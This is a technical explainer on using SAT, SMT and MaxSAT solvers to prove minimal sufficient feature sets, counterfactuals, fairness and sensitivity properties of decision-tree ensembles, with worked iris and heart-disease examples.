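An SMT solver extends SAT with arithmetic and other theories, so it can represent the scores directly. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, gave each tree a real variable for its contribution and each class a real variable for its score. If p stands for "petal length below 2.45", Tree 1 of the iris model becomes

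p → r₁ = 0.42762 and ¬p → r₁ = −0.21853.

Tree 4 has two similar rules for r₄, and the Setosa score is v₁ = r₁ + r₄. If v₂ and v₃ are the scores for the other two classes, a counterexample to a Setosa prediction must satisfy v₂ ≥ v₁ or v₃ ≥ v₁.

One example in the 2019 paper is a model that sorts zoo animals into seven classes, with one single-test tree per class. It classifies a bear as a mammal. Giving milk adds 0.3615 to the mammal score, and the highest leaf for any other class is 0.2853, which birds get for feathers. The solver therefore finds no counterexample when milk is fixed, even if all the other features are free. If milk and feathers are both free, it can find a feathered animal that gives no milk, which scores 0.2853 as a bird and −0.0537 as a mammal.

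The solver's SAT component chooses truth values for the tests, and its arithmetic component checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities can all hold. If they can't, the solver adds a clause that excludes the conflicting choices and tries again. When an inequality sums over hundreds of trees, this clause tends to be long and exclude only a few combinations. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues blame these large sums for the poor scaling of earlier methods.

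### Weighted sums as clauses

The sums can also be written using only Boolean variables. As in the larger variant of the forest encoding, each path gets a variable that is true exactly when the input follows it. Trees 1 and 4 of the iris model have the same two paths, so they can share the variables R₁ (petal length below 2.45) and R₂ (2.45 or more). Setosa's score is then 0.72284 R₁ − 0.41527 R₂, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. An inequality between weighted sums of this kind is a pseudo-Boolean constraint. A cardinality constraint is the special case where all weights are 1.

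Weights make the translation into clauses much larger. One approach goes through the trees in order and keeps a variable for each possible running total. Counting ten trees' votes for one class gives only 11 possible totals, but adding scores from ten trees, each with eight differently scored leaves, can give 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Some totals can be merged because they lead to the same outcome, but scores with many decimal places rarely coincide. Another approach writes the weights in binary and adds them digit by digit, as a computer's circuits do. This takes far fewer clauses, but the solver can infer little from a partly known sum, so it has to guess more. Either way, every rival class needs its own comparison with the predicted class. Izza and colleagues judge that such encodings "may be quite expensive in practice".

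### Maximising the rival's lead

Using MaxSAT avoids writing the inequality as clauses. A MaxSAT solver looks for an assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. For a tree ensemble, the hard clauses describe the features and paths and hold the fixed features at the instance's values. The weighted soft clauses express how far a rival class is ahead of the predicted class.

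Write *W(c, x)* for the score of class *c* on input *x*, *j* for the predicted class, *v* for the instance's values and *X* for the set of fixed features. Leaving ties aside, the fixed features are sufficient exactly when

$$\max_{x:\;x_i=v_i\text{ for all }i\in X}\big[W(k,x)-W(j,x)\big]<0\qquad\text{for every rival class }k\neq j.$$

Each rival is a separate maximisation problem. With Setosa as the predicted class and Virginica as the rival, the iris model gives

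−0.41645 R₃ + 0.16249 R₄ + 0.72452 R₅ − 0.72284 R₁ + 0.41527 R₂,

where R₃, R₄ and R₅ are the three paths through the Virginica trees. Soft clauses need positive weights, so each negative term has to be rewritten. Losing 0.72284 when R₁ is true is the same as gaining 0.72284 when R₁ is false and subtracting 0.72284 in every case. The soft clauses are therefore

- (¬R₁) with weight 0.72284
- (R₂) with weight 0.41527
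- (¬R₃) with weight 0.41645
- (R₄) with weight 0.16249
- (R₅) with weight 0.72452

and the constant to subtract is 0.72284 + 0.41645 = 1.13929. When petal length is 1.4, R₁ and R₃ are true and the other three are false, so all five soft clauses fail. The maximum is 0 − 1.13929, which matches Virginica's score minus Setosa's. For Versicolor, the maximum is 0.64125 − 0.72284 = −0.08159. Both are negative, so petal length is sufficient.

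The check must succeed for every rival class. For example, the model classifies a flower with sepal width 2.5, petal length 4.0 and petal width 1.0 as Versicolor. If only the two widths are fixed, Virginica can't win, because even at its best, with a petal length of 4.85 or more, it scores 0.16249 to Versicolor's 0.24801. But if the petal length drops below 2.45, Setosa wins by 0.72284 to 0.64125. A solver that stopped after the negative result for Virginica would wrongly report the two widths as sufficient. Izza and colleagues write in one passage that a single negative maximum is enough, but their algorithm correctly requires the maximum for every rival to be negative.

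A maximum of exactly zero means the rival can at best tie, and the classifier's tie-breaking rule then decides the prediction. Both MaxSAT papers always treat zero as a failed check. This is safe for proofs because it never accepts an insufficient set, but the input the solver returns may not be a real counterexample. Running the classifier on that input shows whether it is. If the tie goes to the predicted class, the search has to continue for an input on which the rival wins. Ties matter most in majority-vote forests, where the scores are whole numbers.

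A successful check proves that the set of features is sufficient, but the set may include features that aren't needed. For example, fixing all four of the Setosa flower's measurements passes the check, although petal length alone is enough. Both papers state the result as a test for an abductive explanation, which they define as a set that must also be minimal. Proving minimality requires further checks with features removed.

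The MaxSAT formulas are larger than the SMT ones. For an ensemble with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 4, trained on a data set of spoken vowels with 11 classes, the SMT encoding has 2,292 variables and 5,771 constraints, while the MaxSAT encoding has 10,183 variables and 102,611 clauses. The MaxSAT encoding was still faster on average.

### Shortening the MaxSAT search

Finding a minimal set can take dozens of checks, each involving several rival classes. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues therefore adapted a MaxSAT solver called RC2 to reuse work and stop early. They knew of only two solvers that accepted real-valued weights, and only RC2 was core-guided.

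A core-guided MaxSAT solver first uses a SAT solver to check whether all the soft clauses can be satisfied together with the hard ones. If they can't, the SAT solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a group of soft clauses that conflict with one another or with the hard clauses. At least one clause in the core must be left unsatisfied, so the MaxSAT solver adds the smallest weight in the core to a running total. It then relaxes the formula to allow for that unsatisfied clause and runs the SAT solver again. When the formula becomes satisfiable, the total is the minimum weight of soft clauses that any assignment satisfying the hard clauses must leave unsatisfied.

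**Incremental solving.** Only the fixed features change from one check to the next, so the solver can keep the formula for each rival and pass the fixed values as assumptions, which are temporary conditions that apply to a single call. The clauses it learns follow from the formula alone, so they stay valid when the assumptions change. The cores show which assumptions the solver used. If the check succeeds and no rival's core contains a given feature, the solver can free that feature without a separate check.

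A core found in one check often applies in later ones. For example, fixing petal length at 1.4 makes the soft clause (R₅) fail, because R₅ requires at least 4.75. That core depends on no other feature, so it holds in every later check that fixes petal length at 1.4. The solver records what each core depends on (soft clauses, assumptions and earlier cores) as an implication. At the start of a new check, propagation alone identifies the cores that still apply, and each one saves a SAT call.

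**Stratification by weight.** Cores with unequal weights create extra work. If a core contains clauses of weight 0.72 and 0.16, the solver subtracts 0.16 from both and keeps the remaining 0.56 of the heavier clause for later. When almost every leaf has a different score, this can produce a long series of small steps. Stratification reduces the number of steps by starting with the heaviest soft clauses and adding lighter groups in stages. Existing ways of forming the groups worked poorly because nearly all the weights were unique, so the 2022 paper groups them by distance, working from the highest weight to the lowest. A weight joins the current group if it is closer to that group's average than to the average of all the smaller weights. The five weights in the Virginica problem form three groups: 0.72452 and 0.72284, then 0.41645 and 0.41527, and finally 0.16249.

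The solver can stop early because the check needs only the sign of the maximum. In the Virginica problem, the lead over Setosa can be at most 2.44157 − 1.13929 = 1.30228, which would require all five soft clauses to hold. With petal length fixed at 1.4, both clauses in the heaviest group fail, which lowers this bound by 1.44736. The maximum must then be negative, so the solver can stop without processing the other three clauses. It can also stop once it finds a counterexample. Each completed group gives an assignment that describes an actual input, and that input is a counterexample if the rival is ahead on it. With every feature free, the heaviest group alone yields a flower with a petal length of at least 4.75 and a petal width of at least 1.7, on which Virginica beats Setosa by 1.13979.

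The 2026 paper adds a rule for choosing which rival to try first, since one winning rival is enough to end a check. While searching for sets of features that can change a prediction, Izza and colleagues found that the counterexamples came from only a few classes, often the same class many times in a row. They suggest trying the most recent winner first, which may avoid most of the unnecessary calls.

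### One representation for all three

The MaxSAT method was first published for boosted trees, but it needs only leaves that each add a weight to one class. In the general model of Izza and colleagues, the score of a class is

$$W(c,x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\begin{cases}w_t(x)&\text{if tree }t\text{'s leaf for }x\text{ has class }c\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *w_t(x)* is the weight of the leaf that *x* reaches in tree *t*. The three kinds of ensemble fit this model as follows.

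| Ensemble | Trees in the general model | Class of a leaf | Weight of a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote forest | The original trees | The class the leaf votes for | 1 |
| Forest that averages probabilities | One copy of each tree per class | The copy's class | That class's proportion in the leaf |
| Boosted trees | The original trees | The class the tree belongs to | The leaf's score |

The three-tree iris forest with probabilities therefore becomes nine trees. The three copies of a tree have the same paths and can share path variables, so copying lengthens the sums the solver compares but doesn't repeat the hard clauses. A majority-vote forest can also be converted to boosted trees by copying each tree once per class. A leaf scores 1 in the copy for the class it votes for and 0 in the others. In the Setosa copy of Tree 1, both leaves for a sepal length above 5.55 score 0, so a single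 leaf can replace that branch.

According to *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, code that applies MaxSAT to probability-averaging forests has been public since November 2022. The same copying also works for a newer kind of boosted tree. XGBoost (2026) describes an option that grows one tree for all classes in each round, instead of one per class, and stores a vector of numbers in each leaf. An encoder can treat each number in the vector as it treats a class's proportion in a forest leaf.

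## Turning a claim about features into a query

To check a claim about an ensemble's features, a user chooses which features to fix, which to leave free and what prediction to require, then runs the solver. The steps are the same whether the ensemble counts votes, averages probabilities or adds scores. Most examples here use the heart disease forest because a reader can check the answers by hand.

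### The basic query

Take an instance with feature values *v* and predicted class *j*, and a set *X* of features that supposedly determine the prediction. The query is the formula

$$\text{Model}(x)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\;\wedge\;\text{class}(x)\neq j$$

The query combines Model(*x*), the clauses that describe the possible inputs and the trees, with constraints that fix the features in *X* at the instance's values and require a different class. All other features are free. Any satisfying assignment gives a counterexample, and if there is none, *X* is a sufficient set.

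Izza and Marques-Silva state that blocked arteries and chest pain are sufficient for the heart disease patient's prediction of Yes. To check this, we take the forest's 19 clauses, which already require two votes for No, and add (a) for blocked arteries and (c) for chest pain. Tree 1 votes Yes for every such patient, so both No votes must come from Trees 2 and 3. Tree 3 can vote No for a patient with blocked arteries only if circulation is poor, and for a patient with chest pain only if circulation is good. These conditions conflict, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver shows this by propagation without guessing any values.

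The proof holds for all four combinations of circulation and weight, so it covers anyone with blocked arteries and chest pain, not just the patient we started from. Marques-Silva calls such explanations "localized" because they start from one instance but hold across the whole feature space.

If we also free blocked arteries, only chest pain remains fixed and the formula becomes satisfiable. One counterexample is (0, 0, 1, 70), which differs from the patient only in having clear arteries. The solver could also return a patient with clear arteries and good circulation, at any weight. Each of these refutes the claim that chest pain is sufficient, but the patient with good circulation doesn't isolate the effect of blocked arteries, because circulation changed too. To isolate that effect, the user has to fix the other three features.

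With more than two classes, a user may want to know whether the prediction can change to a particular class. The formula must then require that class to outscore every other class, not just the original one. In the boosted-tree iris model, for example, a flower with sepal width 2.5, petal length 4.8 and petal width 1.0 scores −0.41527 for Setosa, 0.16249 for Virginica and 0.64125 for Versicolor. The model predicts Versicolor, even though Virginica outscores Setosa.

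### Many queries from one formula

As in the MaxSAT checks, the solver loads the model's clauses once, takes the fixed values as temporary assumptions, and reuses what it has learned in earlier queries. It treats the assumptions as its first decisions and reports that the query is unsatisfiable if it cannot complete an assignment without reversing one of them. Izza and colleagues ran their MaxSAT method for boosted trees with and without this reuse, and found that reuse made 98.6% of the explanations faster to compute, by a factor of 2.6 on average.

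The same 19 clauses work for any patient whose prediction is Yes. For a patient whose prediction is No, the formula must require two votes for Yes instead. One formula can contain both requirements if each has a switch variable. For example, we can replace (N₁ ∨ N₂) with (¬s ∨ N₁ ∨ N₂), which has an effect only when the assumptions make s true.

The solver can also save queries by reporting which assumptions it used. In the earlier walk-through, all four of the patient's values were fixed, but the proof didn't use weight. That single call therefore also proves that blocked arteries, chest pain and poor circulation are sufficient. The reported set can still be larger than necessary. Here, blocked arteries and chest pain are enough without circulation.

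One answer often settles other queries too. Fixing an extra feature can only rule out inputs, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added. In the same way, an insufficient set stays insufficient when a feature is removed. The heart disease patient has four features and therefore 16 possible sets to fix, but three queries settle them all:

- Fixing only blocked arteries and chest pain is unsatisfiable, so every set that contains both is sufficient.
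- Freeing only blocked arteries gives the counterexample (0, 0, 1, 70), so every set without blocked arteries is insufficient.
- Freeing only chest pain gives the counterexample (1, 0, 0, 70), so every set without chest pain is insufficient.

Algorithms that search for minimal sufficient sets rely on this property.

### What each answer proves

If the query is satisfiable, the satisfying assignment proves a claim that something can happen or refutes a claim that something cannot.

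| Claim | Query | If satisfiable | If unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| These features suffice for the prediction | Fix them, free the rest and require a different class | Refuted by the input the solver returns | Proved for every input with the same values of these features |
| This feature alone cannot change the prediction | Free it, fix the rest and require a different class | Refuted by a value that changes the prediction | Proved for this instance, as long as the other features keep their values |
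| Changing these features can flip the prediction | Free them, fix the rest and require a different class | Proved, with the returned input as an example | Refuted, because no combination of their values flips it |
| This feature never matters anywhere | Use two copies of the model that agree on every other feature, and require different classes | Refuted by a pair of inputs | Proved for the whole feature space |

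Unlike a counterexample, an unsatisfiable answer gives users no input to run through the classifier, so they have to trust that the encoding and the solver are correct.

A proof that changing one feature alone cannot change the prediction does not rule out that the feature matters in combination with others. For example, suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no features, a and b, and predicts 1 when "a or b" is true and 0 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1), it predicts 1. If we free only a, the prediction stays 1 because b is still 1, and the same is true if we free only b. But if we free both, the solver returns (0, 0), which changes the prediction to 0.

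Two successful single-feature checks therefore don't justify ignoring both features. In the heart disease forest, neither circulation nor weight alone can change the patient's prediction. Proving that they can't change it together either requires another query with both features free.

### Why "matters more" needs a definition

The claim "A matters more than B" can't be turned into a query until someone defines "more". Marques-Silva distinguishes selecting features from ranking them, and the basic query only selects them. The order of two features can depend on the definition, as it does for circulation and weight in the heart disease forest.

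| Meaning of "matters more" | Circulation | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can flip this patient's prediction alone | No | No | Tie |
| Has the higher SHAP score | 0.03 | −0.06 | Circulation |
| Has the larger SHAP score, ignoring the sign | 0.03 | 0.06 | Weight |
| Changes the prediction in more of the 16 cases when it alone changes | 2 | 2 | Tie |

Two solver queries answer the question about flipping the patient's prediction. The question about the 16 cases requires counting the counterexamples, not just checking whether one exists. By that count, chest pain (10 cases) matters more than blocked arteries (6), although either one alone can flip the patient's prediction.

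### Flipping sets and nearest counterfactuals

A flipping set is a set of features that, when freed, allows the prediction to change, but it doesn't specify their new values. A counterfactual is a specific input with a different prediction, and users usually want the one nearest to the instance. Marques-Silva notes that some papers use the two terms interchangeably even though they can differ.

The Setosa flower in the boosted-tree iris model shows the difference. Its petal length is 1.4, and petal length alone is a flipping set. With the other features fixed, the prediction changes as follows:

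| Petal length | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.45 | 0.72284 | −0.40355 | −0.41645 | Setosa |
| 2.45 to below 3 | −0.41527 | −0.40355 | −0.41645 | Versicolor |
| 3 to below 4.75 | −0.41527 | −0.06659 | −0.41645 | Versicolor |
| 4.75 or more | −0.41527 | −0.06659 or lower | 0.16249 | Virginica |

The solver may return a petal length of 6 and the prediction Virginica, which is enough to prove that petal length can flip the prediction. But the nearest counterfactual has a petal length of 2.45 and the prediction Versicolor. The solver's first answer could therefore badly mislead a user who wants the smallest change that flips the prediction.

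Finding the nearest input is an optimisation problem that requires a definition of distance. The simplest distance is the number of features that change. Izza and colleagues minimise it by giving each feature a soft clause, which is satisfied if the feature keeps the instance's value. The hard constraints encode the model and require it to predict a different class. The solver satisfies as many soft clauses as it can within those constraints, so the features it changes form a smallest flipping set. A minimal flipping set, from which no feature can be dropped, may be much larger. On forests that average probabilities, minimal flipping sets had 3.31 features on average and smallest ones 1.66. On a data set with 64 features, the averages were 8.14 and 1.46.

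Neither figure measures how large the changes are. For the Setosa flower, changing the petal length to either 2.45 or 6 counts as one changed feature. For the solver to find the smaller change, the formula would also need a penalty for each interval based on its distance from the instance's value.

A robustness query limits how many features can change, but not which ones. It adds a cardinality constraint that at least *m* − δ of the *m* features keep the instance's values. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no change to δ or fewer features can alter the prediction. For the heart disease patient, the formula is satisfiable even for δ = 1, so changing a single feature can alter the prediction.

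### Claims about the whole model

Some claims about a whole model need only one copy of the model in the query. "The forest never predicts Yes for a patient without chest pain" becomes a query that assumes ¬c and requires two votes for Yes. The query doesn't fix a particular instance, so the other three features are free.

Propagation alone doesn't settle this query, because Tree 1 votes No through one path when arteries are blocked and another when they are clear. Suppose the solver guesses that they are blocked. Tree 1 then votes No, so Trees 2 and 3 must both vote Yes, which the earlier hand proof ruled out for patients without chest pain. The solver learns the clause (Y₁ ∨ c) from this conflict, so Tree 1 must vote Yes for any patient without chest pain. After the solver undoes its guess, propagation with the learned clause leads to another contradiction, because Tree 1 never votes Yes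 for such a patient. The query is therefore unsatisfiable.

Testing "weight never matters" is different because it requires comparing two predictions. Weight cannot affect the prediction for the patient with blocked arteries and chest pain, but (0, 0, 1, 70) gets No and (0, 0, 1, 80) gets Yes, although they differ only in weight. We would have to repeat the single-patient query for every combination of the other features, while a two-copy query covers them all at once.

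The formula contains the model's clauses twice, with separate variables for the votes. Both copies share the variables for arteries, circulation and chest pain, but each has its own variable for weight. One copy must predict Yes and the other No. For the heart disease forest, this takes 17 variables and 38 clauses. Trees 1 and 3 don't use weight, so they vote the same way in both copies, and only Tree 2 can change the prediction. It does so only if circulation is poor and the other two trees vote differently from each other, which means clear arteries and chest pain, so the pair above is the only one.

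With more than two classes, the formula has to compare one class with every other class to establish that it wins in one of the copies. In the other copy, the formula only has to require that some class beats that winner. Izza and colleagues build the query this way for majority-vote forests.

We can also use two copies to express claims about the direction of a feature's effect. To check that more weight never turns a Yes into a No, we require the lighter patient to get Yes and the heavier one to get No. The query is unsatisfiable because a weight above 75 can only add a Yes vote from Tree 2.

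### Fairness checks on protected attributes

Replacing weight with race or gender turns the two-copy query into a fairness check. Izza and colleagues count a classifier as individually fair if any two people who differ only in protected attributes get the same prediction. They trained a majority-vote forest of 100 trees on each of four data sets and used a SAT solver to check each forest for fairness.

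| Data set and task | Protected attributes | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | Race, gender | 78.4% | 0.128 | Unfair |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Race, gender | 58.8% | 0.073 | Unfair |
| German Credit, credit risk | Age, gender | 70.0% | 0.421 | Fair |
| Ricci, public-sector employment | Race | 100% | 0.052 | Unfair |

The Ricci forest classifies the test data perfectly, yet it gives different predictions for two inputs that differ only in race. Accuracy on the test data doesn't measure how the forest handles combinations of feature values missing from that data. "Unfair" here means that at least one such pair of inputs exists. The result doesn't show how many pairs there are or whether the people they describe could exist.

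The German Credit result proves that age and gender never change that forest's prediction when everything else stays the same. This may be less impressive than it looks, because about 70% of the applicants in the data set are good credit risks. A forest that almost always predicted "good" would have about the same accuracy and could easily pass the check.

A pass also doesn't rule out indirect discrimination. A forest that uses postcode but not race would pass a check on race alone. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) includes proxy variables in its version of the question. To do this in the formula, we let postcode differ between the copies as well.

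The two-class formula from Izza and colleagues repeats the vote threshold that is too low for an odd number of trees. With three trees, an input with one vote for a class could count as a win for that class in one copy and a loss in the other, so the check could report unfairness between two identical people. The threshold is correct for their own forests, which have 100 trees.

### Sensitivity with a margin

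*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) defines a boosted tree model as sensitive to a set of features if two inputs differ only in those features and the model confidently assigns them to opposite classes. The confidence requirement excludes pairs of borderline predictions, such as probabilities of 51% and 49%, which can make a model fail a fairness check. The paper's slides, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, give the example of two loan applicants, both 25-year-old men, one of whom spends 55,000 and the other 50,000. The model confidently approves one and rejects the other.

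Ahmad and colleagues write the conditions as pseudo-Boolean constraints and use a solver that handles these directly. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that it is NP-hard even for trees of depth 1.

The depth-1 result shows how much harder a two-copy query can be than a fixed-and-free query. A depth-1 tree tests a single feature, so each feature adds a separate amount to the score. A program can therefore easily check whether free features can flip one instance by choosing the worst value for each independently. In a two-copy query, the features that both inputs share must bring the score close enough to the cutoff for the sensitive features to move it across. Finding amounts that add up to a total within a narrow range is a form of the subset-sum problem, which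 is NP-complete.

Varshney and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which a solver finds values that satisfy linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Their method handles more than two classes and scales to ensembles of 800 trees of depth 8. Earlier methods often returned unrealistic pairs of inputs, so this one also keeps the pairs close to the training data.

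### Counting the sensitive cases

One sensitive pair could be a rare exception or one of millions, so *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the cases. Its tool, XCount, divides the feature space into boxes along the trees' thresholds. A box is sensitive if another box differs from it in at most *d* threshold tests on the sensitive features, matches it on all other features, and has a score that differs by more than a chosen gap *G*.

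Their small example has two trees and two features with two thresholds each, which gives nine boxes. With *d* = 1 and *G* = 80, two boxes are sensitive to the first feature. They are on opposite sides of one threshold and score −15 and 70.

The gap is a difference in score, which doesn't always change the predicted class. In a two-class XGBoost model, a gap of 2 could take the predicted probability from 27% to 73%, or from 88% to 98%. Only the first changes the class at a cutoff of 50%.

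XCount uses decision diagrams with numbers at their ends instead of a SAT solver. Building one diagram for a whole ensemble takes too much memory, so the tool splits the problem by allowed pairs of settings for the sensitive features. For each pair, it removes the branches those settings make unreachable and builds a smaller diagram of the differences in score. The same box can appear in several of these subproblems, so adding up their counts could count it more than once. XCount instead samples from the subproblems to estimate the size of their union. In the experiments, each estimate was guaranteed to be within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability.

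Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten data sets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. For comparison, they wrote the problems as clauses and gave them to two model counters, programs that count a formula's satisfying assignments.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Clauses with Ganak, an exact counter | 721 |
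| Clauses with ApproxMC, an approximate counter | 579 |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

XCount solved more than twice as many problems as the next best method, but fewer than half of the total. Its success rate fell below 50% for ensembles with more than 400 thresholds.

Naik and colleagues trained models on the Adult data with increasingly strong L1 regularisation, a penalty that discourages unnecessary splits. The number of sensitive boxes tended to fall as the penalty rose, while predictive performance barely changed. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ in how often a single feature swings the score.

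Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But XCount weights every box equally, so 1% of the boxes isn't necessarily 1% of the range of values or of the applicants. A box between two close thresholds may contain almost nobody, while another may contain half of a bank's customers.

### Glitches

Many sensitive pairs are what a user would expect. If a university admits students above a certain grade, two students with almost equal grades can be on opposite sides of the cutoff. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for a pattern that is harder to justify, which they call a glitch. In their example, students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 are rejected, but one with 8.65 is accepted.

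A glitch involves three inputs that differ only in one feature, so the query needs three copies of the model. The feature's value must increase from *x*⁻ to *x* to *x*⁺, and the output must either rise and then fall or fall and then rise. The size of a glitch is

$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\;|f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{|x^+-x^-|}$$

where *f* is the model's output and the denominator is the distance between the outer values of the feature. A large jump over a short distance therefore counts as a large glitch. At least two thresholds must separate the three inputs, so weight in the heart disease forest cannot have a glitch.

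Chandra and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict whether a breast mass is malignant. One of its features measures how many concave points the cells' outlines have, and a higher value usually indicates a higher risk. With the other features held at certain values, the predicted risk drops sharply and then jumps back up as this measure increases over a tiny range. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

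Glitches are rarer than ordinary robustness violations, in which a small change to an input alters the prediction. For one published classifier, Chandra and colleagues searched around 2,200 test points and found 258 violations and 34 glitches. In 35 of the violations, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change in the prediction was to be expected. For another model, the search found 392 violations and 23 glitches, and nearby training examples had different labels in 389 of the violations. Having fewer glitches makes them easier to review, but a glitch isn't necessarily an error. The breast cancer case is the only one the paper reports showing to domain experts.

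Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given size is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues wrote the query for an MILP solver, Gurobi, and an SMT solver, Z3, and ran it on each feature of 15 models with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Z3 ran out of time on every feature in ten of the models. On one of those models, which has 22 features, Gurobi found glitches in 12 and proved that the other ten had none above the chosen size.

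## Minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction

A set of features that passes the basic query may include some that aren't needed to guarantee the prediction. A sufficient set is minimal if freeing any one of its features allows the prediction to change. The solver can find a minimal set through a series of queries.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual method is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value, which is always sufficient. It then frees the features one at a time, in some order, running the basic query each time on the features that remain fixed. If the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free. An instance with *m* features therefore takes *m* queries.

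For the heart disease patient, (1, 0, 1, 70), the four queries go as follows.

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked arteries | Circulation, chest pain, weight | (0, 0, 1, 70) | Fix again |
| Circulation | Blocked arteries, chest pain, weight | None | Leave free |
| Chest pain | Blocked arteries, weight | (1, 0, 0, 70) | Fix again |
| Weight | Blocked arteries, chest pain | None | Leave free |

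The algorithm ends with blocked arteries and chest pain. It never retests blocked arteries after the first query, even though it later frees two other features. One pass is enough because an insufficient set stays insufficient when we free more features. Suppose the algorithm tests feature *i* while the set *X* is fixed, and keeps it because *X* without *i* is insufficient. After that it only frees features, so the final set *Z* is part of *X*, and *Z* without *i* is part of *X* without *i*, which makes it insufficient too. The same argument applies to every feature in *Z*. Any smaller subset of *Z* lacks at least one of these features, so none is sufficient. Without this property, proving that a set of 30 features is minimal could mean testing about a billion subsets.

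As in the MaxSAT checks, unsatisfiable cores let the algorithm free some features without testing them individually. The core of the second query above can contain just blocked arteries and chest pain, so the algorithm can free weight without a fourth query. It can do this after every unsatisfiable answer, and it never loses a feature it has already kept, because the set would be insufficient without that feature. Izza and colleagues also point to two older algorithms, QuickXplain and Progression, that can need fewer queries because they test features in groups.

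A minimal set can still be long. In Izza and Marques-Silva's 2021 experiments, the sets contained on average about 2 of 21 features for a thyroid data set, 18 of 57 for a spam data set and 35 of 64 for a handwritten digit data set. Removing any feature from a minimal set of 35 would lose the guarantee, but few users would find such a long list helpful.

### Why the order matters

The patient with a weight of 70 has only one minimal sufficient set, so every order of deletion leads to it. For a heavier patient, (1, 0, 1, 80), all three trees vote Yes. Testing the features in the same order as before, the algorithm frees blocked arteries at once, because poor circulation, chest pain and a weight above 75 are enough for Trees 2 and 3 to vote Yes. It then has to keep the other three features. In the reverse order, it frees weight first and keeps only blocked arteries and chest pain.

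Both sets are sufficient and minimal. A user who sees only the set of three might conclude that blocked arteries played no part in the prediction, and one who sees only the set of two might conclude the same about weight. A single run of the algorithm can therefore prove that a set of features is enough, but not that the other features are unimportant. Features tested early are easier to free, so a user who wants an explanation without a certain feature can test that feature first.

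### Conflicts and corrections in the clauses

SAT researchers had studied the same search for other purposes, such as finding why a set of requirements is contradictory. In the correspondence Marques-Silva sets out, the hard clauses describe the model and require a different class, and each feature has one soft clause that fixes it at the instance's value. For the lighter heart disease patient, the hard clauses are the forest's 19 clauses, and the soft clauses are (a), (¬g), (c) and (¬w), where a stands for blocked arteries, g for good circulation, c for chest pain and w for a weight above 75. All 23 clauses together are unsatisfiable.

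A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a group of soft clauses that contradicts the hard clauses, but no longer does so if we drop any clause from it. Here the only MUS consists of (a) and (c). A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a group of soft clauses whose removal makes the remaining clauses satisfiable, and which contains no smaller group that would also work. Here (a) alone is an MCS, and so is (c). The MUSes are therefore the minimal sufficient sets, and the MCSes are the minimal flipping sets. The hard clauses must stay in the formula throughout, because removing any of them would make it describe a different forest.

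Because of this correspondence, existing programs for extracting MUSes and MCSes also work on classifiers. A deletion algorithm for flipping sets works in the opposite direction from the one above, starting with every feature free and fixing each in turn only if a counterexample would still exist. For the lighter patient, it fixes blocked arteries and circulation, but leaves chest pain free because fixing it too would prevent the prediction from changing. It then fixes weight and returns chest pain as a minimal flipping set.

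### How the two kinds of set determine each other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element of each set. As Izza and Marques-Silva note, Ignatiev and coworkers proved in 2020 that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa. The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

If a set of features is sufficient, freeing all the others cannot change the prediction, so the set must contain at least one feature from every flipping set. Conversely, if a set contains a feature from every minimal flipping set, the features outside it do not include a whole flipping set, so freeing them cannot change the prediction. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the flipping sets, meaning the sets that share at least one feature with each of them, and the minimal sufficient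 sets are the minimal hitting sets. By the same argument, the minimal flipping sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

| Patient | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flipping sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 70 | {a, c} | {a}, {c} |
| Weight 80 | {a, c}, {g, c, w} | {c}, {a, g}, {a, w} |

For the lighter patient, a hitting set must contain both a and c to hit {a} and {c}. For the heavier patient, every hitting set must contain c. It must also contain either a, or both g and w, to hit {a, g} and {a, w}. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {a, c} and {c, g, w}, as shown in the table.

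### Finding all the sets, or a smallest one

MARCO, which Liffiton and coworkers published in 2016, lists all the sets of both kinds. According to Marques-Silva, researchers have used algorithms of this type extensively to explain classifiers. Besides the formula for the model, MARCO keeps a small second formula whose variables record which features are in a set. Each satisfying assignment of this formula represents a set whose status is still unknown, and MARCO picks one that is as large as possible.

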